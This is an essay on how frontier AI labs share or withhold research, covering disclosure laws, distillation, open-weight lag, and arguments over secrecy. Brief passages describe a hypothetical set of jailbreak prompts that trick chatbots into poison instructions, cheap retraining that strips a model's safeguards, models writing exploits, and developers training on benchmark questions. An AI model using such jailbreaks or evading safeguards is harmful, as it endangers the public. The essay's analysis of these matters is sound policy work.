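A lab can also share safety research with its competitors without making it public. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, has arranged an agreement among its members to exchange safety information. The agreement's full text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell what members must share or whether a member that shares nothing faces any consequences.

Private exchange between labs could still do some good. A company's lawyers may let staff tell other labs about a weakness they would never let them publish, because sharing it privately carries less risk of bad publicity or of helping criminals. If every large lab then fixes the weakness, the public benefits even if it is never made public. But university researchers, smaller developers and Chinese labs would not hear about it, and nobody outside the labs involved could check that the fix works.

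Labs can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, when they published the results. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that they later came close to agreeing to do it again. A competitor has the expertise and the motive to find faults, but if each company holds embarrassing results about the other, both may prefer to keep them private.

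### What the law makes companies disclose

Such evaluations and exchanges are largely voluntary. California, New York and the European Union have each passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to disclose some safety information, but much of it goes to officials rather than the public.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.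 Readers of a company's documents should therefore be told when something has been left out, which is roughly what METR negotiated for its own readers.

Companies must also report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. These summaries matter because a lab may have its most capable model for months before the public hears of it. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, though the public is to receive an anonymised annual summary of the incidents.

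New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and requires them to publish a summary of the content they used for training. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with its other requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign this chapter give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on the risks and safeguards of each of their most powerful models. They have to publish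 a summary of the report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

None of the three laws requires a company to publish its safety research. A lab could comply with all three if it discovered a better way to test for a dangerous ability, used it on its own models, gave regulators a summary of the results and never explained the method to anyone else. Researchers elsewhere would then have to invent the method themselves.

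## Whether knowledge stays inside the labs, and what outside researchers can still do

Researchers elsewhere often invent a lab's unpublished method independently or learn about it some other way. Secrecy protects the lab only until that happens, which can take days or years depending on the method.

### Staff, rediscovery and published papers

Knowledge probably spreads fastest between frontier labs through staff who change employers, and the labs recruit heavily from one another. A researcher who leaves DeepMind for Anthropic can't lawfully take code or documents with her, but she remembers which experiments failed, and that can save her new colleagues months of work. Almost all agreements not to work for a competitor are unenforceable in California, where several of the largest labs have their headquarters. It is very hard to measure how much knowledge spreads this way, because nobody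 records what new hires tell their colleagues.

Less knowledge probably reaches China this way. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn roughly twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

Independent rediscovery is better documented. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2 in late 2020, it explained little about how the system worked, yet a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. OpenAI also explained little about how it trained o1, the first reasoning model, when it released the model in September 2024, and several other labs had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took, though the figure for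 o1 is a guess.

Epoch AI compares these cases to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. Once a lab announces that something works, its competitors know it is worth paying to search for the method. A lab could prevent this by hiding the result as well as the method, but then it couldn't easily sell the product.

AlphaFold 2 and o1 are famous partly because others caught up, and there is no list of methods that outsiders looked for and never found. There is also some evidence that copying is far from complete. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more of their computing power for experiments than for the final training of their models. If they could learn the leaders' methods directly, they would presumably need fewer experiments.

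Labs that release weights often publish their methods too. DeepSeek, for example, published a training method called GRPO in 2024 and later used it for R1. The model answers the same question several times, a program marks each answer, and training makes the better answers more likely. If answer *i* gets a reward *rᵢ*, and the rewards for the whole group have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the answer's score is:

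*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *m*) ÷ *s*

Suppose one answer in a group of four is right and earns 1, while the other three earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Earlier methods usually trained a second large model to estimate how well the first should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computing power.

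Open research helps the closed labs as well as their challengers. Anyone who reads the GRPO paper can use the method, including OpenAI and Google, which don't have to publish anything in return. Epoch AI points out that the big labs still follow the academic literature for this reason.

Releasing weights doesn't commit a company to writing a paper, though. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, its launch post consisted mostly of benchmark gains (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot disclosed that it had given the model much more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, across hundreds of kinds of task. It was also unusually frank about how it had weakened the model's ability to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. But a launch post is much less useful than a technical report to someone who wants to repeat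 the training.

The open models people download increasingly come without information about their training data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The share of downloads that went to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Because the study counts downloads, part of the fall probably reflects users switching from small, well-documented language tools to large models that generate text and images.

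### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher thousands of questions, keeps the useful answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. The student can gain some of the teacher's abilities, which erodes the lead of the lab that built the teacher, but the student's developer learns little about that lab's methods.

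Much of the evidence that Chinese developers do this comes from their own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's models. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

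Developers around the world use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It isn't illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy an Anthropic model, but defended open-weight models in general (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).

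Sources disagree about how much distillation explains Chinese progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and both sides have an obvious interest, since the case for restrictions is stronger if the gap narrowed through copying than through good research.

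The available measurements fall between these positions. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into four of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 62.1% on a test of hard science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 33.8%. Distilling R1 took as little as 4 billion tokens of output, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from such evidence that distillation could let a developer approach the frontier's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A model trained only to imitate another model's answers also tends to need its own trial-and-error training to reason well across many kinds of task.

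In 2026, Anthropic and other American companies made their models harder to distill, which created a rough natural experiment on how much Chinese developers relied on distillation. Chinese developers then went about two months without a major flagship release, and some observers took this as proof that they had depended on it. Moonshot ended the lull by releasing K3.1 Pro. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) called the model the most direct counterexample to the theory that Chinese models owe everything to distillation, and noted that Moonshot credits its progress to original changes in architecture, such as a more efficient form of attention. K3.1 Pro disproves only this extreme version of the theory, because it is built on Kimi K3, which predates the lull, and Moonshot could have kept any outputs it had collected earlier.

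Borrowing also goes the other way. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. The models' licences permit this, so there has been much less argument about it.

### How long a lead lasts

The lag of open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long a frontier lab stays ahead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a general index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

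Part of Kimi's 93-day lag built up after its release. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Raschka found launch-day lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so the lag for leading open models has followed no clear trend.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. According to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model in this field in October 2026, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, scored about where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They caution that some models' scores rest on only a few tests. GLM-5.3 was at least a month old by then, since a US government body had published an assessment of it on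 17 September.

Other estimates, including several collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, depend heavily on the test used. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two slightly older open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compares scores on 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

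| Who measured it | Ability | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
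| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that the shorter estimates make open-weight models look somewhat better than they are. A developer can raise a model's score on a public test by training on similar questions, or even on the test questions themselves, without improving the model much in general. Closed labs can do this too, so it explains the difference only if open-weight developers do it more.

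These figures also measure how long ago the leaders had what the followers have now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time the followers will need to reach today's frontier. The forward-looking gap could be much longer if American limits on chip exports begin to constrain the followers more.

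Most importantly, a lag in scores doesn't measure how long knowledge of a method takes to spread. Imagine that a lab perfects a new training method in January and releases a model that uses it in June. A competitor releases an open-weight model with the same score in September, so the measured lag is three months. The competitor may have learned the method from a new employee in February, one month after the discovery, and spent the next seven months waiting for chips and training its model. Or it may have reached the score through distillation and better data, in which case the method is still secret in September and may stay secret for years. In either case, the open model came eight months after the discovery, because the lab used the method privately for five months before the release from which the lag is measured.

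The scores therefore can't show whether secrecy works. The lag could hold steady at three months because methods leak at once to companies that are short of computing power, or because methods never leak and those companies find other ways to improve. The lag does show that outsiders can usually study a model roughly as capable as the public frontier within a year, even if they never learn how the original was made.

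### What outsiders can study

Much of today's best independent research starts from a model that someone else paid to train. In October 2026, for example, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 some security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Other groups can download the same model and repeat the experiment.

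This kind of research depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese, continuing to release strong models. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that total downloads of Chinese open models had overtaken those of American ones by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models. If access were restricted, researchers could keep using the versions they already had, but their work would slowly fall behind the frontier.

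Outsiders can also evaluate closed models that labs sell access to, and sometimes work around not knowing how they were trained. Epoch AI tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game nearly ten years old, but worried that their training data included a lot about it, so it also tested them on the sequel, which had only come out that year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but a model relying only on memorised advice would probably have done badly at the new game (Mantell and Stewart).

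Theoretical work depends even less on the labs. A mathematician can study why a training method converges, or how much data a simple network needs, with little or no computing power. University groups can also afford small training runs, which let them control every detail of an experiment.

Training methods can rank differently depending on the size of the training run. The transformer, according to Epoch AI, gives larger savings in computing power as runs grow. Suppose one method saves 20% of the computing power at every size, while another saves nothing in a small run and half in a very large one. A university that could afford only small runs would recommend the first method, and a frontier lab would use the second. The university might not learn that the second method is better for large runs, because it can't afford to test it at that size and the lab doesn't have to publish its results.

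Nobody outside a frontier lab can study a frontier training run directly. Even large public machines are small by the labs' standards. Isambard-AI, the British research supercomputer that opened fully in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's power, shared by researchers in many fields. That is about 0.3% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of that year. Outside researchers also lack the labs' millions of users. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects closed labs to gain an advantage by training models continuously on users' feedback (Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026)). If he is right, universities won't be able to reproduce an important part of training even with unlimited chips.

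### Models that stay inside

Outsiders can't study a model that a lab keeps internal unless the lab invites them in. Some of these models may never be released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that staff at both companies were worried about releasing their newest systems. Her more than two dozen sources said the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast.

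Employees' concern deserves some weight because they have used these models and outsiders haven't. But their fears don't measure how dangerous a model is, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Outside safety researchers may be least likely to get access to the models that most need independent study. They would then have to rely on what the labs and a few invited evaluators chose or were allowed to report.

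Open-weight models can later fill part of the gap. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that could build exploits without human help. Anthropic's own researchers reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could do the same by late September. Outsiders could then examine the ability in detail, about five months after Anthropic's announcement. They still couldn't examine Mythos Preview itself, and a problem specific to how Anthropic trained it might not appear in GLM-5.3.

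Keeping a model internal also prevents competitors from distilling it, because they can't collect its answers. If labs hold back more of their best models, their real lead could grow while the lag measured from public releases stays at three months. Raschka acknowledges that labs' private models may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier.

### Efforts to keep research open

Ai2 has done the most to show that a fully open model can perform well. Epoch AI reports that OLMo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Its training included distillation, so it still relied partly on models whose training is less open. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million to build open models for scientific research.

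Public computing programmes have produced fully open models as well. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, with its weights, code and training data recipe. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations at six for each parameter and token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

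That is about 20 times the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-3, but only a sixteenth of the threshold for California's frontier-model law. A wealthy country's public supercomputer can therefore train a model well beyond the 2020 frontier, with every step open to inspection, but not one near the 2026 frontier.

The American programme, the National AI Research Resource, spreads its help more thinly. Since its pilot began in January 2024, it has given several hundred projects access to computers, data and models, partly donated by companies. This helps with the small-scale work that universities already do well, but no project gets enough to train a large model.

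Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, pledged $100 million in June 2025 to start the Laude Institute, which funds computer scientists who publish their work. The institute promised a new AI laboratory at Berkeley $3 million a year for five years. These sums are large for a university, but Anthropic's rate of spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 would use up the whole pledge in about two days.

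The institute has had more influence through testing than you would expect from its budget. With researchers at Stanford, it created Terminal-Bench, which measures how well AI agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line. Moonshot reported K3.1 Pro's score on the fourth version of the test when it launched the model. Designing a good test costs far less than training a frontier model, and companies that want to advertise their scores have a reason to use the test.

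Some new companies have also promised to be more open than the established labs. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and said it would regularly publish papers, code and technical notes. Its first research post, that September, explained why a model can answer the same question differently even with all deliberate randomness turned off. Servers process requests in groups, and the size of a group can change the order in which the chips add up numbers. Because computers round these sums, a different order can give a slightly different total and eventually a different word. The company published code that fixes the problem, which is useful to anyone who needs to repeat an experiment exactly, but the post didn't explain how to build a better model.

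Reflection AI, founded by two former DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build frontier models with open weights. It said from the start that it would keep its datasets and full training process private, so outsiders would get more models to study but wouldn't learn how to make one.

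## The arguments for and against withholding research

A lab can seldom keep a method secret for good, but even a few months' lead can help the lab and harm everyone else. Whether withholding is justified depends on what the lab holds back and why. Each of the usual arguments holds for only some kinds of research.

### Rivals gain more than the publisher

When Jeff Dean told Google's staff in 2023 that OpenAI had kept up by reading the company's papers, he was making the commercial case for secrecy. Set out in full, it has three premises:

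1. A company that publishes a useful method lets its rivals use the method without paying for the research.
2. The company loses more from this than it gains by publishing.
3. A company may keep its own research private when publishing would cost it more than it gained.

Conclusion: a company may withhold useful methods.

The prospect of helping rivals does seem to discourage companies from doing research. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, found that American companies did more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it. A 2020 draft, which covered 800,000 company publications from 1980 to 2015, found that citations of a company's science had grown faster in rivals' patents than in its own.

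It is less clear that the losses usually exceed the gains, because publishing makes hiring cheaper. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared job offers that the same biologist had received from different employers, since the best scientists may get both higher pay and more freedom to publish, which would distort a comparison between people. Employers who allowed publication offered less pay, by 25% on average in an early version of the study. But *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some would give up publishing without extra pay, while more able and better-trained researchers wanted more money to do so. A secretive lab therefore pays the largest premium for the researchers it especially wants, though a frontier lab can probably afford it.

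Companies also do research so that they can understand other people's. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued that a firm needs its own expertise to recognise a useful outside discovery and apply it quickly. In two of the four industries they examined separately, chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where knowledge leaked more easily. This explains why a company would do research that it can't keep to itself, but not why it would publish, since a lab could employ excellent researchers and read everyone else's papers without releasing any of its own.

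A better commercial reason to publish is that outsiders may improve the work. In 1986 two IBM researchers discovered a material that superconducts at an unusually high temperature, and scientists around the world built on their paper. *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) reports that IBM's sixteen patents citing the paper were worth about $146 million to the company, and that another 563 IBM patents citing the research that followed were worth about $1.9 billion. IBM might have made some of those inventions anyway, so the $1.9 billion may not all be a return on publishing.

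Shvadron tested the idea on papers that American public companies published between 1990 and 2012. Promising papers attract both outside researchers and company investment, so he used a source of attention unrelated to a paper's quality, the luck of appearing in the same journal issue as a prominent author. Companies whose papers inspired more outside research later invested more in science, had more success with patents and kept more of their researchers. The gains were larger in new fields and for companies with other assets that made the research useful.

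Frontier labs' computing power is such an asset because it lets them apply an outsider's improvement on a scale the outsider can't afford. But a lab's closest rivals have this asset too, so the lab could gain from the follow-on research and still lose its lead, especially if it has no patent on the original method.

Companies can also get much of the hiring benefit without revealing their best work. Ahmed's *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research* studied American AI companies using 200 million job advertisements and 1.1 million publications. It found that recruiting led companies to publish more papers, but they chose less commercially valuable ones.

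The commercial argument is therefore plausible for the few methods behind a lab's current lead but weak for most other research. It can justify leaving key details out of a paper, delaying the paper until a product is on sale, saying nothing about a new training method, or keeping a model's weights private. It doesn't justify withholding a method that competitors already have.

Some people would go further and say that a company owes science nothing, because people who didn't pay for its research have no right to it. A more practical argument is that companies may stop submitting papers if journals demand full disclosure. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) preferred that companies publish advances with restrictions rather than hide them entirely.

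Even if companies have no general duty to publish, they should keep their promises, and OpenAI and Google made public promises about sharing research or safety information. Companies also shouldn't mislead their customers or hide a danger from the people exposed to it. A drug maker, for example, can reasonably keep its manufacturing process secret, but not a serious side effect. The labs have also profited from decades of public research, which seems a fair reason to expect them to give something back, though it doesn't settle how much.

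### Attackers gain more than defenders

The case for secrecy on grounds of misuse doesn't depend on profit, and would apply equally to a university:

1. Publishing certain research gives people who want to do harm an ability they would otherwise lack.
2. It helps defenders less than it helps attackers.
3. The resulting harm outweighs the other benefits of publishing.

Conclusion: researchers should withhold that research.

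Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined the first two premises shortly after the dispute over GPT-2. They pointed out that publication makes the most difference to attackers of middling ability, because the most capable could discover the method themselves and the least capable couldn't use it. Which attackers fall in between depends on what a lab publishes. A paper with a deep insight helps skilled groups, code helps less skilled ones, and weights help people who couldn't afford to train the model.

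Critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 borrowed many of their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to respond. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this worked for software because programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, automatic updates deliver the fix to users, and attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw anyway.

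Flaws are harder to fix in some other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete fix was to stop using a master-key system. AI misuse can be harder still to fix because it often exploits normal human behaviour. Criminals have used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects fake voices would help only if someone ran it on ordinary calls, which would be expensive and intrusive and would sometimes flag real people.

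Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse more than prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. But the balance varies with the subject, and some of the dangers have changed since 2020. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of ordinary software flaws, and Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning usually favors delaying publication of such flaws until the software's makers have fixed them. A weakness in a widely used cryptographic algorithm is more like the master-key problem, because replacing the algorithm everywhere takes years. That supports Anthropic and OpenAI's decision in December 2026 to withhold their methods while urging people to move to newer standards.

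Researchers sometimes defend publishing a risky paper by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because if every group used it, the result would be published even if all of them thought it shouldn't be. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good principle for researchers who can influence each other, but a single lab's restraint achieves less if its competitors ignore the principle.

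Their framework also leaves out every benefit of publishing other than security. If *A* is the harm a paper enables, *D* the harm it helps to prevent, and *B* its other benefits, such as economic growth and scientific progress, the researchers should withhold it only if:

*A* − *D* > *B*

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much publishing research helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, and they say this comparison is not enough to decide whether to publish. A lab that cites only the risk of misuse therefore has not fully justified withholding its research.

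Where the argument holds, it mainly justifies omitting dangerous details, delaying publication until a defence exists, and limiting access to a dangerous model. It justifies complete silence only if attackers would benefit from knowing that the attack exists. The argument also applies to some safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) treats research on how a model works internally as relatively harmless to publish, but notes that some research on resisting attacks could teach attackers how to defeat the defences.

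### A closer race leaves less time for safety

A result can be useless to criminals and still be dangerous to share if it intensifies competition between developers. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, set out the reasoning, though he called his analysis preliminary. He was concerned with future AI at or above human level:

1. Sharing methods and code lets more developers build systems close to the best.
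2. A leader with close rivals can't pause, or accept a slower but safer system, without losing its lead.
3. Making very advanced AI safe may require the leader to do one of these things.
4. The added risk outweighs the help that outsiders would give with safety if they could see the work.

Conclusion: leading developers should keep their methods and code private, at least when such AI is near.

Suppose the last stage of safety work takes six months and can't start until the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a one-year lead can do the work and still be first. If a less careful competitor is two months behind, the developer must either skip the work or be overtaken. A safety measure that makes the system run a hundred times slower creates the same problem.

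Bostrom also gave reasons why openness might make AI safer. Developers get less objective feedback on a system's safety than on its abilities, so they can fool themselves about safety more easily and need outside critics more. Outsiders may also care more about the public good because they have less to gain from the product. If every developer expects to share in the benefits whoever wins the race, each has less reason to rush.

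He also thought timing mattered. Methods published long before the critical period will have spread by then, so early openness does little harm. A developer could therefore start open and close later. But if everyone knows it may close, its early openness is no guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI's history fits this closely, since its leaders were already discussing in 2016 when to become less open.

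The argument's weakest assumptions are that secrecy would give the leader enough time and that the leader would spend that time on safety. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the closed frontier, less than the six months in Bostrom's example, although the labs' unreleased models may be further ahead. The leading closed labs also compete closely with each other. A lab with a lead may use it to go faster. When OpenAI restricted one of its models in August 2026 because of possible cyberattack abilities, it moved most of the freed computing power to other models.

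A modest lead could still matter if the leading labs agreed to slow down together, because they would have fewer outside competitors to worry about. To preserve that lead, they could leave training methods out of papers and keep new methods and model weights private. They could also delay each paper for as long as the safety work was likely to take.

The same reasoning counts against withholding safety methods. Bostrom considered openness about them "unambiguously good", as long as it didn't reveal too much else. He generally welcomed openness about a developer's goals and how it governs itself, because this helps competitors trust each other. He was less sure about openness on capabilities, which helps society prepare but might also make competitors race harder.

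### A dangerous method and an unfavourable result

Suppose a lab writes a set of prompts that trick chatbots into explaining how to make a poison. The prompts work on its own model 60% of the time and on a competitor's 20% of the time. The lab has a good reason to keep the prompts secret, but it could still publish the two percentages, the number of prompts and how it judged the answers. An independent evaluator could see the prompts in confidence and confirm the figures.

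None of the arguments for secrecy justifies hiding the percentages permanently. The figures don't explain how to trick a chatbot or train a better one. Attackers could use them to find the weaker product, so the lab could reasonably delay publication until it has fixed its model.

Publishing the percentages might reduce the lab's sales, but that would be because customers had learned something true about the product. The commercial argument for withholding research concerns rivals using the lab's inventions. A company can claim its methods as its own work, but that does not entitle it to keep customers mistakenly believing that its model is the safer one.

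Sometimes the finding and the method are harder to separate. If a lab discovers that a few hours of cheap retraining remove a model's safeguards, attackers could learn what to try from even a one-sentence summary. The lab could still announce that the safeguards can fail, give the details to the people responsible for fixing them and publish more later. It would be omitting and delaying details for a specific purpose, without pretending that the safeguards work.

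### Claims that nobody can check

The first argument against withholding is about what outsiders should believe:

1. People should rely on a claim only as far as they can check it or have independent reason to trust its source.
2. Closure prevents outsiders from checking many of the labs' claims.
3. A lab benefits when people believe its claims, so its word alone is not an independent reason.

Conclusion: outsiders should not rely on those claims.

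In an argument with Elon Musk on X in May 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that "to qualify as science a piece of research must be correct and reproducible" (quoted in Houssard, 2025, *Towards Industrial Convergence*).

A dispute over this principle had begun that same month. The journal *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, without the system's code, and scientists protested in an open letter. *Nature* replied that publishing peer-reviewed work from companies helps to share and verify knowledge, but a scientist writing in Undark could not see how anyone would verify the work without the tools. DeepMind said it would let academics download the model within six months. According to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, DeepMind released the code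 only after hundreds of scientists had signed a petition. The critics had some leverage because DeepMind had published in a journal with a policy on sharing code. They could not have appealed to a journal if DeepMind had announced AlphaFold 3 only on its website.

The conclusion that outsiders shouldn't rely on unchecked claims at all is too strong, because even a biased source provides some evidence. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a lab's new safeguard works. A test gives a good result 90% of the time if the safeguard works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. After one good result, the probability that it works is:

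0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%

Now suppose the lab ran five independent tests and would publish any good result. It would almost certainly have one to publish if the safeguard worked, but it would also have one 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵) if the safeguard didn't work. The same published result should raise your confidence only to about 60%. If you don't know how many tests the lab ran, you can't tell how far to discount the result.

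People can also check some claims by using the product. A programmer, for example, soon finds out whether a model writes working code. But ordinary use gives hardly any evidence about rare failures, so it can't test a claim that a model will almost never help someone make a weapon, and waiting for such a failure would be dangerous.

Peer review only partly substitutes for independent checking. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025, but *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* still questioned its methods and asked what standards should apply when a journal presents a large model as a scientific achievement. Referees can ask for more detail and spot errors, but they normally lack the means to retrain a large model.

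Selective publication is the worst practice under this argument, because it makes weak evidence look strong. Omitting details is a problem when readers need them to check a claim, and delay is a problem when a lab makes an announcement months before releasing the evidence. Refusing access is a problem when a company says a model is safe but won't allow independent testing. Silence is not a problem, because the lab isn't asking anyone to believe a claim.

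### Science advances by sharing results

Silence is the main target of a different argument, which concerns progress:

1. Researchers progress faster when they can build on each other's results.
2. When a lab withholds a result, others have to repeat the work or do without it.
3. The progress lost in this way exceeds whatever extra research secrecy pays for.

Conclusion: closure slows the field as a whole.

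Recent examples illustrate the first two premises well. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reported that after DeepSeek explained how it had trained R1, researchers began using its methods to improve other models' reasoning and to extend them beyond mathematics and coding. When DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3's code, Mohammed AlQuraishi's research group set out to rebuild the system from the paper's pseudocode, partly so that people could train new versions, possibly on private data (GEN, *AlphaFold 3 Angst*). The group had to spend time recreating an existing system, but it would have had far less to work from if DeepMind had published nothing.

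Companies contribute to basic research, so the field loses more when they withhold their work. The best evidence for this is *I, Google* (Yue, 2023), which found that papers at leading AI conferences averaged 115 citations when a company was involved, compared with 38 otherwise. Most of the gap arose because companies worked with stronger researchers. To separate that from the effect of the company, Yue studied 3,965 people who worked for a university and a company at the same time, and compared the papers each person wrote with the company team and with the university team. Company involvement still raised citations by 12% to 44%, depending on the method. It also made a paper 54% more likely to be among the most cited.

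The benefit seems to come from resources such as data, computing power and engineers, since it was greater at companies with more of them. But with their company teams, the same researchers covered a narrower range of subjects, working more on topics such as language processing and less on problems in medicine, biochemistry and physics. Houssard found that papers and code from teams combining academics and company researchers did better than other teams', but that the mixed teams' practices leaned towards industry's.

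These findings cover research that companies chose to publish and people who kept a university post. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who leave universities entirely for industry publish less and patent more. Overall, the evidence suggests that companies can be very good for basic research when they let people publish it.

The third premise is the hardest to establish. A company may invest in research only because it expects to profit from owning the results exclusively, so more openness could mean less research. Suppose secrecy leads companies to do 50% more research, but a third of all their research repeats what another company already knows. The amount of new knowledge is then 1.5 × ⅔ = 1, the same as it would be without secrecy if no research were repeated. Nobody has measured either number for frontier AI.

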